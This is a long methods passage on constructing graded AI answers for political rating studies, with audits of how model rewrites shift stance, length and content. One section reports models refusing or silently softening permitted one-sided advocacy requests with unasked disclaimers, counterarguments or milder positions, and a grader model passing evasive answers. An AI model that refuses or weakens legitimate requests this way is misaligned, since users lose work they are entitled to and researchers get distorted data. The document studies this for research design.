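Stray and colleagues turned one Reddit comment into a question about whether dehumanizing language does damage over time. They kept nearly all of the commenter's wording but dropped a second sentence, which pointed to Germany's strict laws as evidence.

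*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) describes an even smaller change. Some of the study's model-written political prompts didn't specify which conflict they were about. A model repaired them with as few changes as possible, for instance by replacing "both peoples" with "both Israelis and Palestinians". According to Chalkidis, this made the topic clear without changing the user's purpose or stance.

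The same approach works for certainty in an AI answer. Suppose a model has given this (invented) answer about the four-day week:

> A four-day week would **probably** suit most offices. Staff would have an extra day to rest, and teams could drop their least useful meetings. Hospitals and shops would find the change harder, because they need people there every day. Even so, a four-day week **seems to be** the better standard.

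An editor can replace "probably" with "certainly" and "seems to be" with "is beyond doubt". The word count, the reasons, their order and the concession about hospitals and shops all stay the same. If ratings change, the likely cause is the difference in certainty.

The edited answer may still fall short of the most extreme level, because the concession limits how one-sided it can sound and cutting it has side effects. Editing an answer to support a stronger policy is even harder. If level 5 is a law that forbids anyone to work more than four days, an extra day of rest doesn't explain why the government should ban longer weeks. The editor would have to add a new argument, which amounts to writing a new answer. Changing a few words also can't make one of PARETO's balanced answers one-sided, because a quarter of the answer's paragraphs argue for the other side.

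Lukk argues against editing real appeals because they differ in length, complexity and urgency, and an editor who evened out these differences would bring back the influence of a single author. This objection is weaker for a ladder. When all five levels come from the same answer, they share its length, examples and any odd phrasing, so these can't explain a difference between levels.

There is a subtler problem if one level stays exactly as the model wrote it. Suppose that level 3 is the original and the editor has produced the other four, a little clumsily. Raters may prefer level 3 because it reads better, and the results will show a peak at a moderate stance that has nothing to do with stance. To prevent this, the editor can change the same number of words at every level, including the middle one. (Asking a model to make the edits saves work, but it may change more than the stance, as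 a later section explains.)

### Cost and reproducibility

A ladder for 20 questions, with five answers of 150 words each, comes to 15,000 words, which one person can write by hand. PARETO's 1,600 answers would have taken about 240,000 words, so the only practical option was to generate them with a model.

Writing the texts is rarely the largest expense. Stray and colleagues paid participants $2.25 each, and later raised this to $3.00 for conservatives, who were harder to recruit. Payments to the 7,434 participants therefore came to between $16,700 and $22,300 before any platform fees. It makes little sense to save a few days of writing if participants then rate answers that differ in the wrong ways.

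Anyone can repeat a study with the original texts if the researchers publish them. Stray and colleagues released every answer both as the model wrote it and as participants saw it. Generating new texts by the same method is less reliable. Peng and Yang (2025) warn in *Recalibrating the Compass* that studies become hard to replicate when researchers don't fully report their prompts or when a model changes between updates. Their warning is about models that label texts, but it also applies to models that write them. Lukk used dated versions of the tested models where possible, though companies offer these only for some models. Researchers can also prevent unwanted updates by using open-weight models, which they can download and keep.

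The table compares the three sources for a ladder that varies one feature.

| | Written by hand | Generated by a model | Edited from real output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | High, because the writer can repeat every other sentence | Lower, because each level may contain different reasons and examples | High for wording, limited for content |
| Realism | Depends on how well the writer imitates AI answers | High, if the request is one that models answer normally | High for small changes, lower for large ones |
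| Cost | Rises with every text | Low per text, plus the cost of checking | Between the other two |
| Author effects | The writer's habits | The model's habits | Both, though every level shares the model's |
| Making more by the same method | Needs detailed writing rules | Needs the full prompt and the same model version | Needs the original answer and a record of the edits |

If the study also includes an openly partisan answer that differs from the others in several features at once, a model can generate it from scratch, since it doesn't need to match them.

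### Why the user's question must stay the same

People judge an answer as a reply to a question. PARETO's participants read the user's prompt above each answer, and some of their complaints were about how the answer fit the prompt. Among comments on default answers that people strongly disliked, 26% said the answer ignored the user's perspective or context, and 15% said it failed to address the question. An answer that suits one prompt could draw either complaint under another.

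Stray and colleagues also found significantly lower approval after politically charged prompts than after neutral ones (p < 0.01), whether the prompts were somewhat or very charged. The reason is unclear because the models wrote a new answer for each prompt. Charged prompts may have led to worse answers, or people may have judged similar answers more harshly below a charged question.

Either explanation would be a problem if a researcher got the strong answers by asking a charged question and the mild ones by asking a neutral question. Approval would probably fall from level 1 to level 5 even if nobody minded a strong stance.

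Two questions meant to be neutral can also differ in their effect. Chalkidis compared templated prompts, which insert a topic into a stock sentence such as "What is your opinion on [X]?", with prompts that a language model wrote freely, guided by instructions and real examples. The two kinds were matched on topic, the user's purpose and the user's intended stance. GPT 5.4 mini then answered the prompts, and three judge models placed each answer on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral.

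With neutral prompts, the average stance of the answers was 0.48 points from neutral when the prompts were templated and 0.07 when they were freely written. The gaps were largest on climate change, where negative numbers mean a lean towards urgent action. When users asked for information on it, the average was −1.63 for templated prompts and −0.39 for freely written ones, a difference of more than one step on the scale between prompts meant to ask for the same thing. The templated prompts used the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which Chalkidis thinks the model took to imply that the problem is severe.

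Wording matters less on some topics. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the total difference between neutral prompts, while requests for information about immigration gave almost identical averages (0.00 and −0.02). Judge models assigned the scores, and human readers might have scored the answers differently. But a researcher can't easily tell in advance which phrases will push a model's answer to one side.

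The safest course is to generate every level from the same question, word for word, and show that question to every rater. It doesn't have to come from a real user. Three human annotators judged Chalkidis's freely written prompts about as likely to come from a real person as genuine ones. The freely written prompts had an average rank of 1.26 (lower is better), compared with 1.25 for genuine prompts and 1.53 for templated ones.

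The results will then apply only to that wording. To test a second wording, the researcher needs a full ladder for it too, because giving each question only some of the levels would mix up the two effects again. Writing five levels for all ten prompts on each of PARETO's issues would take 1,000 answers for one side. A smaller test uses five answers, each written to fit both a neutral and a charged question. For each answer, half of the raters see it under one question and the rest see it under the other. Any difference in approval between the two groups, beyond chance, would then come from the question.

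## What happens when a safety-trained model is asked for the most extreme answers?

A language model may refuse to write the strongest answer in a graded set, or it may write a weaker one than the researcher requested. A weaker answer is harder to spot than a refusal because it still looks like a reply to the request.

Suppose a researcher asks a model for an answer arguing, without reservations, that every city should make its buses free. The table uses invented replies to show six ways the model could fall short.

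| What happens | Example |
|---|---|
| Full refusal | I can't take a side on this issue. |
| Partial compliance | I can't write the whole argument, but it could mention lower costs for passengers and faster boarding. |
| Disclaimer | Every city should make its buses free. I wrote this on request, and it isn't my own opinion. |
| Added counterargument | Every city should make its buses free, although taxes would have to replace the lost fares. |
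| Attribution | Supporters argue that every city should make its buses free. |
| Milder position | Every city should make its buses free for people on low incomes. |

*Softening* covers disclaimers, added counterarguments, attribution and milder positions. Some of these do little harm if they appear at every level. For example, the same disclaimer under all five answers can't explain a difference between them. But if the model adds disclaimers only to its strongest answers, raters may be reacting to the disclaimer rather than the stance.

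An answer that is milder than requested is the hardest problem to detect, because no particular phrase identifies it. Automatic checks can also miss a reply that avoids the task. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, acting as a grader, sometimes passed pairs of answers in which one seemed helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. A person should therefore compare each answer at the most extreme level with the written definition of that level.

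Full refusals also have different causes. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) separate error messages and canned refusals, which recur word for word, from refusals the model composes itself. They assume error messages and canned refusals come from moderation rules, often in a separate filter that checks the prompt or the answer. Refusals in the model's own words probably come from its training and can vary between attempts, so measuring how often they occur takes more than one request.

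### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to stay neutral by default, but neither forbids strong arguments on ordinary policies. Under OpenAI's published rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), a model should cover both sides when asked about raising taxes on the wealthy. It should also generally write an argument from any point on the spectrum of opinion if a user requests one. In one example, a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. The approved answer begins immediately with the case for low buildings, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation.

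A second example shows that an answer can comply with the rules and still be useless as the most extreme level of a scale. When a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved answer lists his achievements, but only after explaining that they were not necessarily "good" in a moral sense and that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. OpenAI has acknowledged that its rule on requests from any point of the spectrum could be interpreted in many ways.

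Users can't override some of the other rules. The model must not praise extremist agendas that promote violence, or demean people for traits such as race or religion. It also must not write content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person or demographic group. It may write a persuasive speech for a candidate to give to a general audience, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities.

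These limits can affect the two sides of an issue differently. On immigration, one side's most extreme position might be to expel everyone of a certain religion, and a model that argued for this would break the rule on hateful content. Arguing for open borders, the opposite extreme, would not break that rule. More refusals on one side therefore don't prove that the developer prefers the other side.

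The way developers measure bias helps explain softening. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), a grader model penalises five habits. One is presenting political opinions as the model's own, which a model can avoid by attributing claims to supporters. Another is amplifying the user's political slant, which a model can avoid by taking a milder position. A third is covering one side more than the other, which a model can avoid by adding counterarguments. OpenAI makes an exception to the third if the user has asked for a one-sided explanation, but its definitions of the first two contain no such exception. The remaining habits are dismissing the user's viewpoint and refusing a political question without a valid reason.

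OpenAI built this evaluation to help test and train its models, but the prompts are questions rather than requests for advocacy. Training against these habits could plausibly also soften the one-sided texts that users ask for, but this is unproven.

According to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints on request, in terms that supporters would recognise. But Anthropic has also used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit written character traits. One trait is that Claude doesn't produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". Another is that it explains different perspectives with nuance and doesn't defend only liberal or only conservative positions. A request for the strongest possible case for free buses fits the aim but conflicts with the traits, so Claude may compromise by softening its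 answer.

Developers also face outside pressure. A US executive order of July 2025 aimed to keep "woke" AI systems out of government use, although it wasn't clear how companies could comply (Axios, *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025).

The rules also change over time. The examples above come from the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither entry lists a change to the political rules, but both mention unspecified small edits. For Claude, the final authority is a longer document that Anthropic calls its constitution, and the company admits that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

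### How often models refuse or soften

Early versions of ChatGPT became more evasive over a few months. Ghafouri, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *AI in the Gray*, gave successive OpenAI models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test of political views. In results that another researcher collected in December 2022, ChatGPT avoided taking a position on only four statements. By May 2023, it avoided taking a position much more often. When the newest model was given a statement about protectionism and told to pick one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", it replied that it had no personal opinions and summarised both sides.

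Those models are long obsolete, and Anthropic's tests of 2025 models found few outright refusals. The tests used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair made the same kind of request from opposing political perspectives, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. Even-handedness measures whether both prompts in a pair received similarly helpful answers.

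| Model | Refusals | Answers that acknowledged opposing views | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5% | 46% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 35% | 94% |
| Grok 4 | Near 0% | 34% | 96% |
| Llama 4 | 9% | 31% | 66% |

Counterarguments were far more common than refusals for all four models. They may be less common in answers written for a ladder, because some of Anthropic's prompts asked for an opinion or an evaluation of evidence, where a balanced answer is appropriate. Anthropic was also testing its own products with its own grader. When it regraded a sample with GPT-5, the two graders' scores for the models were strongly correlated, though less so for opposing views (0.76) than for even-handedness (0.86).

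These figures don't show which side a model resists more. Llama 4's low even-handedness score shows that it often treated the two prompts in a pair unequally, but not which prompt got the worse answer. Neither company's post gives refusal rates by topic or by side, and OpenAI calls political refusals rare without giving a number. OpenAI found that emotionally charged liberal questions made its models less objective than charged conservative ones did, but this measures how models react to a user's slant, not whether they will argue for a side on request.

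Whether a model refuses probably depends partly on the topic. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages and found refusals in 3.3% of 156,486 responses. Refusals and omissions mostly seemed tailored to the provider's domestic audience. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and the prompts only asked for information. Still, a researcher who wants answers about politicians should check whether the model comes from the politicians' own country.

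OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, so even the newer figures are a poor guide to what a current model will do. Anthropic tested Claude with the standing instructions from its chat website, which ask for even-handedness, so a researcher who uses the model through its programming interface (API) may see different rates. The practical solution is to run a pilot with the exact model and settings of the planned study, using perhaps 20 requests for the most extreme answer on each side. Anthropic's published prompts and grading instructions could serve as a starting point.

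### How missing answers distort the results

A study of 20 issues might need one level-5 answer for each side of each issue. If the model produces a usable answer for 18 issues on side A but only 9 on side B, then only 7 to 9 issues will have level-5 answers on both sides.

Suppose that readers actually treat the two sides exactly alike. Nine of the issues are calm and eleven are heated, and on every issue approval falls by five points between level 4 and level 5. The model has no trouble with the calm issues, so all the missing answers are on heated ones. The researcher would see these averages:

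| | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm issues (9) | 65 | 60 |
| Heated issues (11) | 45 | 40 |
| All 20 issues, nothing missing | 54 | 49 |
| Side A, 2 heated issues missing at level 5 | 54 | 50 |
| Side B, 11 heated issues missing at level 5 | 54 | 60 |

At level 5, side B appears to be ten points more popular than side A. Approval of side B also seems to rise by six points at the top of the scale, when it really falls by five on every issue. Both errors arise because the model failed on the issues where readers approved least anyway, and the average for side B rose when those issues dropped out.

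The researcher could compare the sides only on the nine issues where both have a level-5 answer. Both sides would then score 60, and the false gap would disappear. But the results would apply only to calm issues, and a study of contested questions usually needs the heated ones.

Keeping the softened answers causes a different problem. Suppose that the 13 missing answers were softened and not refused, and that the researcher puts them at level 5 anyway. On the 0–100 scale of perceived extremity, level-4 answers sit 35 points from the midpoint and proper level-5 answers sit 45 points from it, while the softened ones sit only 25 points from it. The average distance at level 5 is then

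- side A: (18 × 45 + 2 × 25) / 20 = 43 points
- side B: (9 × 45 + 11 × 25) / 20 = 34 points.

Level 5 answers are eight points stronger than level 4 answers on side A, but slightly milder than level 4 answers on side B. Comparing the two sides at level 5 would therefore mean comparing strong answers with moderate ones, and side B might get better ratings just for being milder.

Judging by Anthropic's figures, a failure rate as high as 11 in 20 would be unusual if only refusals counted as failures. It would be more plausible if answers with unrequested counterarguments also counted. Answers at the mild end of the scale can fail too, as some did when Hosking and colleagues instructed a model to sound uncertain.

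### What to do when the top level is missing

The simplest step is to ask openly for what the study needs, such as a one-sided opinion piece, labelled as advocacy, for research in which people will also read the other side. This is consistent with OpenAI's rules. In one of their examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the approved answer to a question about the policy begins with a plain "No". Anthropic lets API users configure Claude to reflect their values and perspectives, within its usage policy. If the model still declines, the researcher should record the refusal and get the text another way rather than disguise the request.

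If participants will see the label "advocacy", it should appear at every level. Otherwise the label is another way level 5 differs from the other levels.

The researcher can also write the top level by hand. This is quick if the levels differ only in certainty, but if they differ in policy position, the top level needs new arguments. The same person should then write or edit all the levels, so that the step from level 4 to level 5 isn't also a change of author.

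Published human advocacy, such as newspaper opinion pieces and campaign leaflets, is another source of strong answers. It shows how committed people argue, which helps a writer who has no strong feelings about the issue. But campaign texts are often emotional and refer to particular events or opponents, and they may be much longer than an AI answer. After an editor has removed all this, the result may be closer to a new text than to an adaptation. Sources for the two sides should be of the same kind, since an angry leaflet and a measured newspaper column would differ in much more than which side they take. The researcher may also need the publisher's permission.

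If one side has no good level-5 answer, the study can stop at level 4 on both sides. This keeps the comparison fair but would miss any threshold between levels 4 and 5. If the ratings curve is flat, the researcher can report that strength made no difference up to level 4, but not that people don't mind extreme answers.

For most studies, editing by hand is the best choice when only certainty varies, and lowering the top level is the safest when the policy position varies. The researcher needs to use the same method on both sides, even if the model failed on only one, so that a change of author can't cause a difference in ratings.

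The researcher should also keep a log of every request, including the ones that worked. For the example above, the published summary might look like this:

| Level 5 | Requests | Refused | Softened | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | 20 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Side B | 20 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The full log would add the prompt, the model version, the date, the kind of refusal or softening, and any regenerated answers. It helps to set the same maximum number of attempts for both sides in advance.

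The date matters because companies adjust how firmly their models write. According to its release notes, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more measured tone in February 2026. In March it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". If a researcher generated level 4 with the February model and level 5 with the March one, these changes could increase or reduce the difference in stance between the two levels.

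### Ethics review and debriefing

Strong political answers can change the opinions of the people who rate them. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a single AI answer shifted people's views. An ethics committee will want to know how large such effects might be, whether they could last, and why the study needs the most extreme level. The last question is useful to the researcher too, because a ladder that stops at level 4 may be enough to answer the research question with less risk. More caution is appropriate shortly before a vote on the same issue.

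Participants should know before they agree that they will read one-sided political texts, and they should be free to stop. The texts can be extreme without making false claims. The researcher should check every fact and figure beforehand, because confident wording can hide errors.

A study deceives participants if it presents human-written answers as the work of an AI system. The researcher can avoid this by telling participants that the answers come from people, AI systems or both. If the study only works when participants believe that an AI system wrote everything, the researcher has to justify the deception in the ethics application and correct it in the debriefing.

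In a good debriefing, the researcher explains that some answers were one-sided on purpose, says who or what wrote them, and offers an equally strong answer from the other side. Participants who were deceived should also be able to withdraw their data then. These steps don't guarantee that participants' opinions return to where they were, but the researcher can check by measuring opinions before the first answer and again after the debriefing.

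The application should also cover what happens to the texts afterwards. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit political campaigning, including generating political messages at scale. Answers for a rating study have a different purpose, but a few hundred persuasive texts could be just as useful to a campaign. Researchers should check the provider's current terms before generating the texts and mark any they publish as research material.

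## What else changes when a model rewrites an answer to a different strength?

When a model rewrites one answer at five strengths, the versions will usually differ in more than their stance. Any such extra difference is an *off-target change*, and it may affect ratings. The table lists eight kinds, with invented examples from answers about free city buses.

| Feature | Possible off-target change | How raters might respond |
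|---|---|---|
| Length | The strong version has 190 words and the mild one has 140. | They may think the longer one is more thorough. |
| Fluency | The model fixes a clumsy sentence in one version. | They may prefer the version that reads better. |
| Structure | Only the strong version has headings and bullet points. | They may find it easier to skim. |
| Factual claims | A figure for passenger numbers appears in the strong version. | They may find it convincing, or know that it is wrong. |
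| Number of arguments | The strong version adds cleaner air to the reasons. | They may think the case is better supported. |
| Emotion | "People without cars" becomes "people left stranded". | They may feel sympathy, or feel manipulated. |
| Politeness | "You may want to consider" becomes "You need to accept". | They may find the answer rude. |
| Question answered | The mild version covers whether buses should be free, and the strong one covers how to pay for them. | They may feel that the strong version misses the point. |

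Whether a change is off-target depends on what the researcher wants to vary between levels. If the levels are meant to differ in emotional language, the phrase "left stranded" is on target, but a more far-reaching policy is off-target.

The most detailed evidence comes from two studies in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). Both are about ordinary help with writing, so they apply only by analogy to rewriting an answer at different strengths of stance.

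### A trial of essay writing with AI help

In the first study, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without AI help and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as much as they liked. Of those 55, the researchers classed 28 as using it lightly or not at all, because they reported that it wrote less than 40% of their text and the chat records agreed. The other 27 were heavy users.

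GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the group without AI help. For example, if 40% of the essays written without AI help had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them.

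The experiment randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have relied on the model more, and might have written neutral essays without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, although including light users would make any effect look smaller.

Abdulhai and colleagues also print two heavy users' conversations with the model, and both users asked for balanced text. One asked for an introduction arguing that people need some money but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The other asked for an "objective" paragraph, then a "subjective" one, then a synthesis. The model may well have made other essays more neutral, but the trial can't separate its influence from the habits of the people who relied on it.

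### Eighty-six essays revised by three models

The second study used drafts that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so no model could influence their original opinions. The students argued for or against self-driving cars, then revised their drafts after an expert commented on them. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the results with the students' revisions.

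Each model received five instructions:

| Name | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay. |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar word count. |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar. |
| Completion | Treat the draft as a first paragraph and finish the essay. |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth. |

The name "minimal" is misleading because the prompt in the article's appendix doesn't limit the model to necessary corrections, although the article describes it that way. The results are better evidence of what happens when a model may rewrite freely at a fixed length, which is close to what a researcher gets from "make this stronger and keep the length".

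The models changed the wording even when the length was kept the same. The researchers compared word frequencies before and after revision, using a measure that is 0 when they are identical. The students' own revisions typically scored 0.2 to 0.3. The "minimal" rewrites averaged 0.57 to 0.62 when the models also saw the expert's comments, and Claude Haiku changed the vocabulary less under the general instruction (0.48). "Minimal" rewrites also had 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives, while the students typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found a similar loss of first-person language when models rewrote personal narratives. The models also expanded contractions, and "I cannot stop crying" sounds more distant than "I can't stop crying".

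Emotional vocabulary increased too, as measured with a list that links English words to emotions. In general revisions, the models used 37% to 54% more positive words, 24% to 38% more negative words and 17% to 53% more words associated with trust. The students' changes were again mostly below 5%. A word list counts "safe" the same way even when the phrase is "not safe", so these figures don't show how emotional a reader would find the essays.

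To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The distance between two embeddings has no natural unit, but distances from the same embedding model can be compared. Without the expert's comments, the shifts were as follows:

| Model | Grammar instruction | "Minimal" instruction |
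|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.039 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.051 | 0.240 |

The grammar instruction therefore moved the essays only a ninth to a fifth as far as the "minimal" one. Adding the expert's comments roughly tripled the grammar shift. On a second embedding model, the shift rose from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Abdulhai and colleagues emphasise that models change the meaning even when given expert feedback and told to correct only grammar. But the experts had also commented on claims, evidence and reasoning, so the models had two conflicting tasks. Someone building a ladder would therefore do better to give a narrow instruction with nothing else attached.

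Even a grammar edit can change a stance. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku made three changes to this conclusion:

- It removed "perhaps", so the conclusion sounds more certain.
- It wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is a reason to support the cars.
- It added that America isn't ready "until we can implement them efficiently", so the opposition is now conditional.

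The edit made the conclusion firmer in certainty and milder in policy, and the reason no longer supports it.

Another student was wary of self-driving cars and would not buy one. The student's own revision took a firmer stance, adding a statement that society should not popularise the cars and arguments about jobs and attention. GPT-5 mini's general revision instead supported "continued development" and recommended a cautious, phased introduction. As a result, much of the essay was about how to introduce the cars rather than whether they are a good idea. The revision also added impaired judgement as a partial cause of the car accident in the student's opening story. The grammar version was much closer to the draft but still added a closing sentence about "new risks and uncertainties".

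Abdulhai and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is. The students also changed their content, so their revisions are a poor standard for preserving meaning. The study covers only one topic and three of the smaller models of 2025. Above all, nobody asked a model to strengthen or weaken a stance, so the study doesn't show how well models follow that request.

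### Improvements that nobody requested

Rewriting can also raise an answer's ratings by making it read better. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked models to improve arguments, including essays from the same student collection. Two reviewers compared originals with rewrites by Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. They preferred the rewrite 79% of the time on average, although they agreed with each other on only 66% of the texts. So if a model rewrites one level of a ladder, every level needs the same kind of rewriting, as with editing by hand.

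The models merged sentences and used longer words. They shortened most collections of texts by 5% to 37% on average, but made a collection of very short arguments about 40% longer. Llama 3.1 often added a headline to each paragraph and sometimes used bullet points. When a student had cited references, it invented more. The rewrites also had fewer sentences that gave reasons, but Huber and Niklaus suspect that this is mainly because the model merged them with others. Someone who only counted such sentences could therefore wrongly conclude that arguments had disappeared.

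Huber and Niklaus found that Llama's rewrites were slightly less positive on average than the originals, at 11.4% compared with 13.2% on a scale from −100% to +100%. This may still be compatible with the increase in emotional words that Abdulhai and colleagues found, because Huber and Niklaus measured the balance between positive and negative language, which can stay the same when both increase. The models and instructions also differed. A researcher who wants to hold emotion constant should count positive and negative words separately.

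### Asking a model for more or less strength

The closest test of asking a model to write at a given strength concerns persuasive style. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral rewrite short texts to sound more or less persuasive at a similar length. Three annotators compared each of the 2,697 rewrites with its original. The models tended to write a bit more when increasing persuasiveness and less when reducing it, and Llama 3 strayed furthest from the original length.

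The annotators' majority verdict matched the instruction more reliably when the model was told to make a text less persuasive than when it was told to make it more persuasive. For texts from the debate forum ChangeMyView, the verdicts on the "more persuasive" rewrites matched the instruction no better than chance. Most of the original texts came from sources known for persuasive language, so the model may have had less room to make them more persuasive. If stance behaves the same way, it could be safer to write the strongest answer first and have a model weaken it, but this is untested.

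Pauli and colleagues also found that giving Llama 3 different personas changed how persuasive its paraphrases were, even though the request didn't mention persuasion. This is a problem for prompts that use a persona to change certainty, like those of Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*. They wanted to know whether the confidence of a model's language matches its real certainty. GPT-4 first explained why it considered a political statement true or false, and GPT-4o then wrote a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation. The prompts asked for the following:

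| | More assertive | Less assertive |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About the same as the original | About the same as the original |
| Evidence | All of it | All of it |
| Wording | Definitive language and strong, clear points | Uncertain language, with possibilities rather than facts |
| Speaker | A confident CEO | Someone unfamiliar with the topic |
| Audience | The CEO's company | Not specified |

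The first two rows show good control of length and evidence, at least in the prompts' instructions. The last two rows add differences besides strength of stance. A CEO has authority over the audience and presumably knows the business, while the other speaker lacks both. Raters who disliked the assertive version might be objecting to its bossy tone, and raters who disliked the cautious one might not want advice from someone who doesn't know the subject. The cautious prompt also instructs the model to give all the evidence but avoid stating facts.

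The middle version was GPT-4's original explanation, the only one GPT-4o had not rewritten. If raters prefer rewritten text, as Huber and Niklaus's reviewers did, the middle version could get lower approval for reasons unrelated to assertiveness.

The prompts did produce the intended order of perceived assertiveness in a survey of 467 people in the United States, who each rated four explanations from 0 to 10. But Ghafouri and colleagues asked only about assertiveness, so the ratings can't show whether the versions also differed in arrogance, expertise or clarity. A safer instruction for a ladder would leave out the personas: "Replace hedges with definite wording. Keep the speaker, the facts, the reasons and the order of the sentences."

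### Auditing a rewrite

Even a careful instruction can fail, so the researcher should check each rewrite before anyone rates it. The example here uses the answer on the four-day week from the section on writing and editing:

> A four-day week would probably suit most offices. Staff would have an extra day to rest, and teams could drop their least useful meetings. Hospitals and shops would find the change harder, because they need people there every day. Even so, a four-day week seems to be the better standard.

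Suppose that the researcher asks a model to make this answer more certain and change nothing else, and gets this (invented) reply:

> A four-day week is clearly right for every modern employer. Exhausted staff would finally get the rest they deserve, teams would drop their pointless meetings, and productivity would rise. Hospitals and shops could adapt by staggering their shifts. Governments should therefore make the four-day week the legal standard without delay.

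The hand edit described in the earlier section is a useful comparison because it only replaced "probably" with "certainly" and "seems to be" with "is beyond doubt".

Software that highlights differences between two texts can show which words a rewrite keeps in their original order. Here, the hand edit keeps 46 of the original 50 words, but the model's rewrite keeps only 18. A rewrite that keeps few of the words may still have the same meaning, but someone needs to read it closely to check.

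**List the claims before and after.** This check finds the most serious problems in the example.

| Original | Model's rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Suits most offices | Suits every modern employer | Broader position |
| Staff get an extra day to rest | Exhausted staff get the rest they deserve | Same benefit, with added emotion and a new claim that staff are exhausted |
| Teams could drop their least useful meetings | Teams would drop their pointless meetings | More certain, as requested, but also harsher |
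| No claim about productivity | Productivity would rise | New factual claim and new argument |
| Hospitals and shops would find it harder | They could adapt by staggering shifts | The objection becomes a problem with a solution |
| Seems to be the better standard | Governments should make it the legal standard | New policy, and an answer to a different question |

Two people should list the changes separately and then compare their lists. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators who checked claims rewritten by language models agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. One person's approval is therefore weak evidence that a rewrite preserved the meaning. At the strongest level, the lists will also show softening, such as an added counterargument.

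**Measure length and readability.** The Flesch reading-ease score is a common measure of readability, and a higher score means easier text. Its formula is

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

| | Original | Hand edit | Model's rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Sentences | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Syllables | 68 | 69 | 80 |
| Reading ease | 79 | 77 | 59 |

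The model's rewrite is 20 points harder to read because it uses longer words, such as "productivity" and "governments". A researcher who checked only the word count would have missed this and accepted the rewrite.

**Embedding distance can help the researcher decide which rewrites to read first.** With hundreds of rewrites, the researcher can calculate how far each one moved from its original and begin with the largest shifts. But the distance is a single number, so it can't separate the intended change in stance from other changes. It can also be small when an edit matters. Removing "perhaps" or reversing a comparison changes very few words, so most of a long answer would still match. All three answers on the four-day week might end up close together because they share a topic. The researcher therefore still needs to check the list of claims when the distance is small.

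**Readers who don't know which version they are seeing can check for unintended changes.** Some rate the original and others rate the rewrite, both unlabeled, on features that should have stayed constant, such as clarity, politeness and emotion. A small panel can easily miss a real difference. If politeness ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% margin of error for the difference between versions is almost a full point with 20 readers per version, so finding "no significant difference" would mean very little. With 200 per version, the margin is about 0.3 points.

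Readers who disagree with a firmer stance may also rate the answer as unclear or rude. To check for this, the researcher can record readers' own opinions and see whether ratings still differ between strengths among those who agree with the answer. Questions with a checkable answer, such as how many reasons the text gives, should be less affected.

In the example, the hand edit passes the first three checks and could go to readers. The model's rewrite has already failed because it changes the policy, the arguments and the question as well as the certainty. Correcting those extra changes would take longer than making the hand edit.

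If many rewrites fail, the researcher can check whether the request for strength is the cause by giving the model a neutral instruction and auditing the result in the same way. One option is "Rephrase the following text", one of the prompts that *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used to study rewriting in general. Changes that also appear after the neutral instruction probably come from rewriting itself, and the next section covers double rewriting, which tries to cancel them out. If the new arguments and policies appear only after a request for more certainty, that request needs to change.

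## Can the side effects of rewriting be prevented or corrected for?

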